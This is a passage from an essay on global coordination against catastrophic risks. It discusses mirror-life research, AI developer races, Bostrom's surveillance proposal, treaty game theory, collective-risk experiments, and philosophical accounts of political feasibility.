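No laboratory has to follow the warning, however, and the number able to build a mirror-image organism will probably grow. Chemists have good reasons to make individual mirror-image molecules. The body breaks them down slowly, so they might make long-lasting drugs. Better tools for this harmless work could eventually make it easier to build a whole mirror-image organism. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, if the number of capable laboratories rose from two to twenty, the chance that at least one misjudged the danger would rise from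 29% to 97%. The true probabilities are unknown, but the chance would still rise with the number of laboratories.

In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the work. So a scientific community can stop promising research without waiting for a treaty. But that pause lasted less than a year and the participants could expect to resume their experiments, whereas restraint on mirror bacteria might have to last for generations.

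It might also become harder to decide fairly whether to end a moratorium on mirror life research. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among only those able to take a risky step can leave out people who judged it dangerous and therefore never developed the ability. If biologists who abandon mirror life lose the relevant skills, a later vote among laboratories still able to do the work would give too much weight to those who were always less worried. A wider vote would avoid this problem but would include many people who know little about the biology.

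National laws could bind the researchers in each country, but the disagreement would then be between governments instead of laboratories. The government that judged the work most favourably could permit it, and determined researchers could move to that country.

### A few developers of advanced AI

Only a few companies can afford the enormous computing power needed to train the most capable AI systems, so their decisions matter most to the risk from advanced AI. If a million people cancel their subscriptions to one company's products, the company loses some revenue but can probably still train its next system. Its managers could remove whatever risk that system would pose by deciding not to train it, unless a competitor built something similar. Citizens have more influence when they persuade a government to set rules for all developers at once.

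The five-actor example is a fair model of this situation and shows why displacement is such a concern. A developer that slows down may lose customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that such competition pressures developers to release systems before testing them properly, and that developers may fail to act together even when they all recognise the problem.

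The number of dangerous actors could also grow after a system has been built. Grey and Segerie expect that one motivated person with AI assistance might do what once required a team of experts and substantial resources. An agreement among the leading developers could limit what anyone builds, but it would do much less to reduce the risk from systems that thousands of people can already download and modify.

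In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that restraint on AI is harder to achieve than past agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. His reasons are that the same AI system can have civilian and military uses, outsiders cannot easily verify what a developer is doing, no safe substitute offers the same benefits, and barriers to entry are low. He cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to using thousands within two years, despite international talks about controlling such weapons.

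His conclusion warrants some caution because the article is a preliminary working paper and its ranking of problems by difficulty depends on his own scoring. Two countries at war are also the least likely to hold back, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what companies or governments could agree on in peacetime. Low barriers to entry make existing systems harder to control, but the cost of training the most advanced ones still keeps most potential competitors out.

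What a pledge to slow down obliges a developer to do matters more than how many people sign it. Employees who call for a slower pace do not bind their employer. A chief executive who says the industry should slow down has not promised that her own company will, and a company can usually leave a voluntary accord without penalty. Governments that agree to hold talks have not committed to anything further. Such steps may lead to stronger commitments, but they do not lower the risk until somebody cuts back on dangerous work or does it more safely.

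A promise can also be conditional, as when four of the five actors promise to stop only if the fifth does too. If the fifth refuses, they all continue and the risk stays at 9.6%, even though the four could have reduced it to 2% by stopping anyway. But if the fifth would have responded by taking over their work and raising its own risk to 10%, the four lose nothing by waiting, and their offer gives the fifth a reason to join.

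### The dangers of forcing everyone to take part

If one refusal can be fatal, the group may be tempted to compel everyone to comply, even at the risk of permanent tyranny.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* why compulsion might seem necessary. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would have destroyed cities even if nearly everybody had wanted peace, and no government could have removed all the world's glass and metal. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world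 output for over a decade, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction remained unlikely. He regards the question as open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction regardless of punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Even if the police stopped each of them with 99.9% reliability, about eight would still succeed, which is far too many if the weapon could kill everyone.

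To illustrate what an adequate surveillance system might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone must wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings in real time, and officers would investigate suspicious behaviour. At his illustrative price of $140 per person, this would cost roughly $1.1 trillion a year. One country's refusal could defeat the system, since a single malicious person there might start a global pandemic. Bostrom therefore argues that surveillance would have to be combined with global governance strong enough to make every state comply. A world government or a dominant superpower could provide this.

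He acknowledges that such a system could protect dictators from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, no rival state would remain to show that people could live differently. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers overall. He argues that governments may have to prepare early, because a dangerous discovery might leave them only hours or days to respond. But a surveillance system that is ready to be switched on is already a danger, because someone with bad intentions could take control of it.

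Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think that proposals of this kind could help to create the dystopias they are meant to prevent. Governments have often used emergencies to gain powers that they then kept. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it became part of the basis for mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which did not clearly make anyone safer. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found higher death tolls where governments had more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster. The correlation may not be causal, since badly governed countries might have both more emergency powers and more deaths.

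Cremer and Kemp's strongest criticism is that the powerful states, military industries and large technology companies that create many of the dangers would also control the surveillance. Watching ordinary citizens would not stop a government from building a pathogen in its own laboratory. They add that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

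Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies early, and let citizens' assemblies and voters decide which risks are acceptable. They cite the 1976 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon as evidence that this can work, since it seems to have curtailed research on military weather control. This may have been an easy case, because governments gave up a weapon of doubtful value. A ban on a more useful technology would still need some way to deal with a country that ignored it.

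But the number of people the authorities have to watch matters a great deal. Inspectors who enforce a ban on building something dangerous might need access to only a few dozen laboratories or data centres, where staff already expect checks. Once the means of destruction are cheap and common, the authorities might have to watch nearly everybody. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that researchers would not need their own machines. These measures threaten liberty much less than freedom tags, though they would lose their value if people found a way to make the same material at home.

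## What makes a large group coordinate

Whether people, firms or states join a voluntary effort depends partly on what each gains by joining, which can be very different from what the whole group gains.

### Why large groups do too little

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. When a city cleans its air, the residents who refused to help pay breathe it too. A resident who pays receives only a tiny part of the benefit of her payment, so if she cares only about herself, she will free-ride (leave the cost to others). In a larger group, her share of the benefit is smaller and the members are harder to organise. Olson concluded that large groups usually need selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Taxes, for example, work because the state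 fines people who don't pay them.

Preventing extinction is an extreme case. On Kosonen's cautious inputs, a $10,000 gift to AI safety lowers the donor's own chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the gift is worth a tenth of a cent to her and $8 million to the world's population. On the most favourable inputs used earlier, it is worth 50 cents to her and $4 billion to everyone. So a donor who considered only her own safety would never give, although the gift is worth between 800 and 400,000 times its cost to everyone together.

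People who have not been born yet would benefit too, but they cannot pay or negotiate. *Scream of Greta* (2022) argues that governments can bargain over the harm their emissions do to other countries today, but that the bargain leaves out the harm to future generations, who cannot take part. Extinction within this century is a little different, because it would also kill people alive now, who have their own reasons to prevent it.

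The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver objected that a shared benefit often costs the same however many people enjoy it. A larger group is then more likely to include someone who is rich or concerned enough to pay for it. For example, one country largely paid for asteroid detection. Olson also assumed that people are self-interested. A donor who cares about everyone's safety as much as her own counts the full $8 million, so she has no reason to free-ride. Such donors exist, but few governments value foreigners' lives as much as their own citizens'.

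### Two games

How much a country gains by leaving the work to others depends on how each country's effort produces the benefit. Suppose two countries each decide whether to make an effort that costs 4 units. In a prisoner's dilemma, each effort might give both countries a benefit of 3 units. The table shows one country's net gain or loss.

| Prisoner's dilemma | The other country acts | The other country does nothing |
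|---|---|---|
| It acts | 2 | −1 |
| It does nothing | 3 | 0 |

Each country gets 1 more by doing nothing, whatever the other does. Both therefore do nothing and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had acted.

In an assurance game, one country's effort might achieve nothing by itself, while two efforts together give each country a benefit of 6.

| Assurance game | The other country acts | The other country does nothing |
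|---|---|---|
| It acts | 2 | −4 |
| It does nothing | 0 | 0 |

A country now wants to act if the other does. Neither country gains by free-riding, but either may still hold back for fear of acting alone. With these numbers, acting is worthwhile only if the other country is more than two-thirds likely to act. It is harder to be confident that everyone else will act in a large group. If a hundred countries all had to act, and each was independently 99% likely to do so, the chance that all the others would act would be only 37% for any one country.

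Cutting emissions is close to a prisoner's dilemma, since each country bears the cost of its own cuts and cutting a tonne does about the same good whatever others emit. Eradicating a disease can be an assurance game, because a country can safely stop vaccinating only when every other country has eliminated the disease too. An arms race, or a race to build advanced AI, could be either. It is an assurance game if each rival would rather go slowly together than win, and a prisoner's dilemma if each would most like to race ahead while the others hold back. The rivals may not know which game they are in, because they cannot observe one another's motives.

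Some dangers fit neither game. A biologist who thinks mirror bacteria could kill her has reason not to make them, regardless of what her colleagues do, and a country that could deflect an asteroid would do so even if nobody helped.

### How many countries will keep a treaty

No court or police force can make a country join a treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many countries would take part anyway if they faced a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version of his model, an effort costs the country that makes it c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of d, where c is greater than d. If z countries make the effort, each of them gets

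dz − c,

and each of the others gets dz.

Countries that sign the treaty decide together what to do, so they make the effort only if it leaves them better off as a group, which requires more than c/d signatories. Let k be the smallest whole number greater than c/d. If exactly k countries have signed and one leaves, the effort no longer leaves the others better off, and they stop too. The country that left loses everything the treaty gave it, so it would have done better to stay. If more than k have signed, one can leave without ending the treaty, saving c and losing only d. The treaty therefore shrinks to k members.

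Suppose each country that makes the effort lowers its own payoff by c = 4 and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by d = 3. The number of countries that sign, k, is then 2. Among five countries, the two that sign get 2 each, while the other three get 6 each for doing nothing. If all five had made the effort, each would have got 11.

The next table applies the model to 150 countries when d is 1.

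| Cost of the effort | Countries that sign | Gain per country if all 150 took part | Average gain per country from the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 148.5 | 2 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 140.5 | 9.4 |
| 49.5 | 50 | 100.5 | 33.5 |
| 149 | 150 | 1 | 1 |

All 150 countries sign only when the cost is nearly as large as the benefit. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. A smaller treaty can do more good, as in the row with 50 signatories, although nearly all its benefit goes to countries that don't sign.

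Threatening to punish free-riding may not prevent it, because countries would probably not carry out the threat. In theory, any number of patient countries can keep cooperating if they all threaten to stop for ever as soon as one does. But suppose there are 150 countries, and each one's yearly contribution costs it 4 and gives every country a benefit of 3. If one country left, it would gain 1, and the other 149 would each have to give up 443 a year to punish it. They would rather renegotiate and keep cooperating, and a country thinking of leaving knows this.

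Making countries keep their promises does not solve the problem either. International custom requires a state to comply with treaties it has signed, but leaves it free not to sign. In this version of the model, no more countries join the treaty even if every signatory can be trusted completely.

Barrett (1994) found that when many countries share a resource, treaties improve little on what the countries would do anyway, and later models mostly agreed. Karp and Simon (2012) showed that this consensus depended on the formulas economists had chosen, and identified conditions in which a large stable coalition can form even when there is a lot to gain from cooperating. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) found that a small coalition can grow into a large one if signatories cooperate only partially. But negotiators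 may have to choose between a narrow treaty that demands a lot and a broad one that demands little. Barrett's model therefore explains well why large treaties are hard to sustain, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many countries will sign a particular treaty.

### When everyone knows where the danger begins

A catastrophe with a known threshold can remove a country's incentive to free-ride. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) considers a disaster that all countries will suffer unless they jointly cut emissions by a certain amount. If the disaster would cost each country much more than its share of the cuts, each will want to do its share as long as the others do theirs. This is an assurance game, and a treaty can solve it by setting each country's share. If the disaster is less costly, each country may still prefer to do less than its share, even though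 all of them would gain by avoiding the disaster.

#### Six players and a shared target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether people would reach a known target together. Each group had six players, who received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120, each player kept the money she had left. Otherwise, she lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

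The table shows how much a player can expect to keep by giving or withholding the last €20 if the other five give €100 in total.

| Chance of losing the money if the group fails | If she gives €20 | If she gives nothing | Her gain from giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €16 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €0 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | −€16 |

If the others give much less than €100, the group fails anyway and she wastes her €20. If they reach €120 without her, she keeps €20 more by giving nothing.

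At a 90% risk, five of the ten groups reached the target and the other five narrowly missed it. Groups generally failed at the lower risks, which is not surprising, because at 10% a group that reaches the target is worse off than one that never tries, and at 50% it is no better off. Only the 90% condition tests whether people can coordinate when doing so clearly benefits them all.

Barrett thinks half the groups failed in that condition mainly because the players could not communicate or make a treaty. He calculates that if they could, and one player dropped out, the other five would do best to give €84 between them and leave her to pay the last €36. She could expect to keep €4 whether she paid or not, while the others would keep €23.20 each. She would have kept €20 by staying in the treaty, so she would have no reason to leave.

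#### Lower risks and larger losses

Hardly anyone puts the risk of extinction this century as high as 90%, but people would also lose much more than €40. *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) models players who may lose other property if their group fails, like farmers who fail to build a dam and lose their houses as well as their harvest. In one example, a group of five needs three contributors. Contributing costs a tenth of the benefit at stake, and a group that fails has a 20% chance of losing everything.

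A player in this example decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other four contribute. If they choose independently, the chance of this is at most three in eight. Her expected gain is therefore at most 7.5% of the benefit, less than the 10% she has to contribute. If she could also lose a house worth as much as the benefit, her expected gain could reach 15%, and contributing could be worthwhile. In Chen and colleagues' model, a stable outcome in which nearly everyone contributes appears as the property at risk grows.

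A larger loss can therefore make up for a lower risk, but only for someone with a reasonable chance of affecting the outcome. A self-interested person in a group of millions has almost no chance of affecting it, however much she stands to lose.

#### When nobody knows the target

Suppose the players in the 90% game know only that the target lies between €0 and €240, with every amount equally likely. The average target is still €120, but each player faces a very different choice.

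| What she can expect to keep | The other five give €20 each | The other five give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She gives €20 | €11.00 | €3.50 |
| She gives nothing | €19.00 | €4.00 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. All six players would do better if everyone gave €20, since each could expect €11 instead of €4, but each player does better individually by giving nothing. One player's €20 no longer decides whether the group avoids disaster, because it raises the chance of reaching the target by only one twelfth.

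In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg compared groups that knew the target with groups that did not. The great majority of those that knew it gave enough, while most of the others gave so little that catastrophe was certain. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how uncertain the target was. Theory predicts that groups will succeed if the uncertainty is below a certain level and fail if it is above. When the uncertainty was large, the groups almost always failed to avoid catastrophe.

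These results are discouraging for most efforts to prevent extinction, because nobody knows how much safety research is enough or how many warheads the world can safely keep. People who fear a catastrophe want joint action, but that fear alone doesn't give each of them a reason to contribute. A complete ban can be easier to coordinate on, since everyone knows what it requires. For example, scientists can agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria without agreeing on how many would be dangerous.

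### Voting on behalf of later players

Players in these games protect themselves as well as one another. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied people who could only help those who came after them. Groups of five, called generations, shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

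When players chose separately, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none lasted to a fourth group. In another 20 games, each group voted on how much to take and everyone received the median vote, and all 20 pools survived.

The difference is large because one greedy player can empty a pool when people choose separately, but it takes three to win a vote. If each of five players independently has a 68% chance of being moderate, there is a 15% chance that all five are moderate and an 81% chance that at least three are. Voting also reassures people who are willing to hold back only if others do. The share of moderate players rose to 88% under voting, which makes a moderate majority 99% likely.

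Hauser and colleagues also tried binding only three of the five players to the vote. In simulations based on the players' actual choices, 1.5% of pools survived for 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. For a group of states, this result matters more than the success of the fully binding vote, because no world parliament can bind a state that refuses to take part, whereas a national parliament can bind citizens who voted against a law.

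### What a game can show about states

Most people who play these games are students, although Hauser's players were workers hired online, according to Evonomics. They play for small sums and represent only themselves, whereas a government answers to voters and can spend years negotiating. Governments also differ in wealth and power far more than players who each start with €40. Milinski's results therefore don't imply that states have a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

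An experiment can show whether one feature affects people's choices, because researchers can change that feature and keep everything else the same. If groups that know the target usually reach it, and similar groups that don't usually fail, uncertainty probably makes cooperation harder for diplomats too. But diplomats have ways of dealing with uncertainty that the players lacked, and the games did not test how well these work. In an interview with Columbia Magazine, Barrett calls game theory "a structured way of imagining" how countries might behave with and without a treaty.

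The groups in these experiments are also tiny. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups had three, seven or eleven people, and even very simple communication helped. *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compares single groups of nine with groups divided into three teams of three. It supports the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's view that many smaller joint efforts can work better than one global effort, which is encouraging because a large group can often be built from smaller ones.

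Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed could learn to do better by playing again. People could not learn to prevent extinction this way, because nobody would be left to try again after failing.

### Ways to make joining worthwhile

#### Conditional promises

In an assurance contract, people promise to contribute only if enough others make the same promise, so no one has to fear acting alone. In the assurance game above, such a contract replaces the loss of 4 with 0, so a country risks nothing by signing. The economist Alex Tabarrok has proposed that the organiser should also pay the people who signed if the contract fails, which gives them a reason to sign even when they expect it to fail.

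People choose a contract's threshold, so they can set one even when nobody knows where the danger begins. For example, a treaty could require countries to restrict some research only if all 150 of them sign. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, countries may not believe this threshold will hold, because they could change it, unlike a physical threshold. If one country refuses to sign, the other 149 would gain by restricting the research anyway, so that country can expect them to change the rule. Most treaties gain more members than they need to take effect, which Barrett interprets as a sign that these minimums mainly help willing countries to coordinate.

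#### Payments and penalties

In the example with five countries, a third signatory would pay 4 and gain only 3, but each of the other countries would also gain 3. The two original members could therefore compensate it for its loss of 1 and still be much better off. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, rich countries had good reason to ban the harmful chemicals whatever others did, but poorer countries had less to gain and needed payments to make joining attractive.

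The protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, which gives those countries a reason to join and producers less reason to move there. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains 1 by doing nothing, so any penalty greater than 1 would make acting the better choice. Trade penalties are more believable than a threat to abandon the treaty, because members can impose them without giving up the protection they want. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, similarly recommends letting cooperators punish defectors while continuing to cooperate. But countries that impose penalties lose some trade themselves, and a powerful country can retaliate.

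#### Checking who keeps their word

Conditional promises do little if members can't see whether the others keep theirs. Irwin recommends telling the public more, and more quickly, about who is cooperating. Publicity may not be enough, though. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a game in which players made more ambitious pledges when others could name and shame them, but then broke those pledges and gave barely more than players who faced no such review. Verification therefore helps most when those who break their word face consequences, and it cannot help with a country that has promised nothing.

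#### Correcting beliefs about other people

People who would join if others did may stay out because they underestimate how many others feel the same. *Biased perceptions explain collective action deadlocks* (Santos, Levin and Vasconcelos, 2021) cites research in China, the United States and Germany which found that the public and political elites underestimate other people's support for climate action.

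One model shows how mistaken beliefs about how many others contribute can prevent cooperation. People meet in groups of eleven and benefit once enough of the group contribute. More people have to start contributing before it spreads if everyone underestimates the number of contributors, and fewer if everyone overestimates it. A population can also get stuck when contributors and non-contributors each think their own behaviour is more common than it is. The contributors believe they have already reached the threshold, and the others think reaching it is hopeless, so nobody changes.

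Publishing accurate figures on public support should help people who underestimate that support, but it could discourage people who overestimate it. An organiser would need to know how much support there is and how much people think there is. Opinion surveys are only a rough guide to actual support, because someone who favours climate action may still not want to pay for it.

### When people disagree about the danger

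These remedies are much harder to use when people disagree about whether a danger is real. Someone who refuses to help because she thinks a risk is negligible is not free-riding, since she sees no benefit to share in. She will regard a penalty for staying out as unjust, and if most voters agree with her, a democratic government will struggle to impose one. Argument may not resolve the disagreement either, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

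The game with a €120 target shows how much disagreement a small group can tolerate. Suppose some of the six players doubt the danger and give nothing, while the rest think they face a 90% risk and would pay up to €36 each to avoid it. With two doubters, the other four can still reach the target by paying €30 each. With three, the others would each have to pay €40, which is all their money, so the group fails.

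The players who believe in the danger can also pay a doubter to take part. If she thinks the risk is only 10%, she needs slightly more than €16 to make up for giving €20. The other five could pay her about €3.20 each and still keep almost €16.80. This is most useful when nobody else can do her part, as with a laboratory that doesn't believe its own experiments are dangerous. But paying doubters also gives people a reason to pretend to doubt.

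Honest doubt is often hard to distinguish from self-interest. When people argued about whether smoking was dangerous, smokers and employees of tobacco companies were more likely than others to think it was safe. A company that would lose money by slowing its research may likewise find warnings about that research unconvincing. People who earn their living by studying a danger may exaggerate it for similar reasons.

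People who disagree about the size of a risk can sometimes agree on a measure to reduce it. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk from AI. At $10 million per life, it is worth $3,800 to someone who accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and $100,000 to someone who accepts Ord's 10%, if we treat his figure as an estimate of extinction. Both should support the programme if it costs them $1,000 each, but only the second should at $20,000 each. A group that wants broad support should therefore start with cheap measures, or with ones that people want for other reasons, such as protection against ordinary disease.

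Making a measure inexpensive does not help a group coordinate when people disagree about whether it would make extinction more or less likely. One person may think a national pause in AI research would prevent a disaster, while another thinks it would let a more reckless country take the lead. Each would pay to stop what the other wants. They need evidence about how the other country would respond, and an agreement to pause only if that country also pauses might satisfy both.

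People sometimes don't believe a danger is real until a disaster happens. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) describes circumstances in which rational players make a catastrophe certain even though they would all gain by avoiding it. Countries could avoid this by giving up some sovereignty so that others can enforce an agreement, but historically they have been unwilling to do so until after a catastrophe.

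## What evidence would show that coordination is feasible

Barrett's model and the laboratory games explain why large groups often fail to coordinate, but some groups have succeeded. Their history is the best evidence about the premise that people can feasibly form a large enough group and keep it together. How to judge that evidence depends on what "feasible" means, since a treaty can be feasible even if nobody expects governments to sign it.

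### Between possible and likely

*Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, roughly defines a state of affairs as feasible if people could bring it about. It proposes two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. An outcome passes the categorical test only if no hard constraint, such as a law of nature, prevents an agent from bringing it about. Under the comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if an agent who tries to bring about the first is more likely to succeed. That likelihood depends on soft constraints, such as the economy, political institutions and culture, which make success harder but can be changed by people.

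Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts both ideas in terms of probability. An outcome O is feasible in the categorical sense if some agent has an action A for which

P(O | A) > 0.

The degree of feasibility of an outcome O is P(O | max A), the probability of O given the action most likely to bring it about. She thinks this degree matters more in politics than the categorical test does. Almost any proposal that breaks no law of nature passes the categorical test, so passing it is little reason to favor a proposal.

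Suppose a president has a 5% chance of proposing a worldwide ban on making mirror bacteria. If she proposes it, there is a 60% chance that other governments will adopt it and keep to it. If she doesn't, there will be no ban. The ban has a 3% chance of happening, but it is 60% feasible for her, because philosophers judge feasibility by assuming that the agent tries. They assume this because unwillingness is no excuse. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, illustrates this with David Estlund's example of a lecturer who could easily dance like a chicken in front of her students but almost certainly never will, because nothing could persuade her to.

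Feasibility also requires more than possibility. Stemplowska denies that repairing a patient's heart is feasible for someone with no medical training, even though that person might succeed by extraordinary luck. The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood say an action is feasible only if the agent would have a reasonable probability of success if they tried. The four-step argument uses "feasibly" in the same sense. Stemplowska assumes that "reasonable" means at least 50%, though she is open to a higher or lower figure.

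An effort can be worth making even when its chance of success is well below 50%. A 20% chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is an expected reduction of 0.2 points, twice the 0.1-point threshold for a material reduction. Lawford-Smith therefore treats feasibility as one consideration to weigh alongside how good the outcome would be and how risky it is to pursue.

Feasibility also depends on time. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can become able to by taking a class. Likewise, a government that cannot inspect foreign laboratories today might gain the means to do so within ten years. She also counts an action as a way of achieving an outcome only if the outcome would be fairly stable, so a ban meant to protect people for a century does not succeed if it lasts only two years.

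Hamlin adds that measures can each be feasible alone but not together. A finance ministry might afford a large programme against pandemics or one against dangerous AI, but not both. Values can conflict in the same way. Bostrom's freedom tags might stop nearly every rogue biologist, but they involve universal surveillance, which a society cannot have if it insists on privacy.

### A group that does not exist yet

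It is much harder to say what it would mean for a group that nobody has formed to try something than for a president to try it. Stemplowska imagines everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose doing so next Tuesday. Nobody could tell them all what to do by then, and they have no way of deciding anything together. But if they all tried, nearly all would succeed, so a definition of feasibility based on trying implies that the feat is highly feasible, and as feasible for three billion people as for three. The same definition would make peace through universal kindness more feasible than peace through a reformed United Nations peacekeeping force.

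Stemplowska's remedy is to count a joint action as feasible only if some conceivable incentive would lead the people involved to do their parts, and they are able to know what their parts are without learning it from the offer of the incentive. Suppose two people are in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, and they can save a life by pressing the same number. Both badly want to save it, but if they choose at random and cannot communicate, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance. With a telephone, they would be almost certain to succeed. So better communication can make a joint effort feasible even if it changes nobody's motives.

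Lawford-Smith excludes unorganised crowds because only an agent can bring something about. A fruit-pickers' union can pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they rot, but one willing picker among many unwilling ones cannot, even though there are enough pickers to do it. In *What 'We'?* (Lawford-Smith 2015), she argues that it is a mistake to assign obligations to people who lack such organisation.

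A group that exists may still be less able to act than it looks. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) derives a group's ability from what its members can do. She concludes that the German army under Hitler probably lacked the ability to overthrow him, even though it had weapons, training and access to him. A soldier who began to organise a coup would probably have confided in an informer sooner or later and been executed. Some officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed.

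Forming a group is itself a joint action. A person may have good reason to help only if she expects others to help too, and they may be waiting for the same assurance from her. Lawford-Smith notes that this regress stops only when somebody believes the others will do their share. An organiser can sometimes give people this belief, for instance with a conditional promise.

Evidence of feasibility should therefore show that some existing person or organisation can do something that has a good chance of getting enough others to join and stay. Feasibility depends on who is acting. Lawford-Smith ignores the acting agent's own motivation but counts everyone else's as a soft constraint on that agent's success. On this view, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, and much less feasible for Australia to take them in while he refuses. Similarly, the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed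 states could dismantle their weapons if they all chose to, but a campaigner has only a small chance of persuading them.

Stemplowska counts an action as feasible for people if any incentive, even an offer of immortality, would get them to do it, so a feasible action can still be extremely unlikely. This definition makes sense for deciding whether the nine leaders have an excuse, but a campaigner deciding how to spend the next ten years needs Lawford-Smith's version, which takes the leaders' reluctance into account.

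### Five tests for a past success

A past success is good evidence that a proposed effort is feasible to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. It had the same structure as the proposed effort.
2. Researchers have compared its effect with what would have happened without it.
3. Members could check whether the others were complying.
4. The agreement held when some members could gain by breaking it.
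5. A measurable stand-in for the risk fell.

Lawford-Smith's classification helps in comparing the structures of group tasks. Besides threshold goods, it includes incremental goods, which increase with every contribution, and cases of joint necessity, in which the group achieves nothing unless every member acts. The search for asteroids is an incremental good, so its success gives little reason to expect success with a ban that fails if a single laboratory ignores it.

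An agreement is evidence that coordination is feasible if it meets four conditions. It must have led governments to do something they were not already going to do. There must have been a way to check whether members complied. Members must also have kept the agreement when they were tempted to break it, since they may keep one for years simply because nobody wants to break it. Finally, the agreement must have improved a measurable proxy for extinction risk, because a well-coordinated group can still work on the wrong thing.

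Few efforts meet all five conditions. The smallpox campaign succeeded everywhere, but hardly any government wanted to keep the disease. Biologists' restraint on mirror bacteria is recent, and they would gain little by breaking it, so it doesn't show that the restraint would survive temptation. Outsiders can hardly check most voluntary pledges by AI developers. Climate policy has excellent measurements but a poor record of meeting its targets. The laboratory games allow careful comparisons, but they are structured very differently from a treaty among nuclear-armed states.

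### Why survival proves little

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 and has not died out. This is weak evidence that anyone's efforts reduced the risk of extinction, since humanity would probably have survived without them.

Suppose successful coordination lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% per century. The chance of surviving one century is then 96% with coordination and 95% without it. A person who started out 20% confident that the coordination worked, and then watched humanity survive the century, should become

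(0.20 × 0.96) / (0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 20.2%

confident. At those rates, humanity would have to survive for more than 6,600 years before survival was twice as likely with coordination as without it. Yet the reduction of one percentage point is ten times what counts as material.

Survival would be stronger evidence for coordination if extinction were likely without it. If the risk were 50% per century without coordination and 10% with it, surviving one century would raise an observer's confidence in coordination from 20% to 31%. But this calculation assumes the observer could have found that humanity had died out, and nobody would be left to find that. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.

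No one can rerun the twentieth century without the hotline between Washington and Moscow or the arms treaties. At best, people can estimate what would have happened to something measurable, such as the ozone layer or the number of warheads.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs and similar chemicals, and every member state of the United Nations has since joined it.

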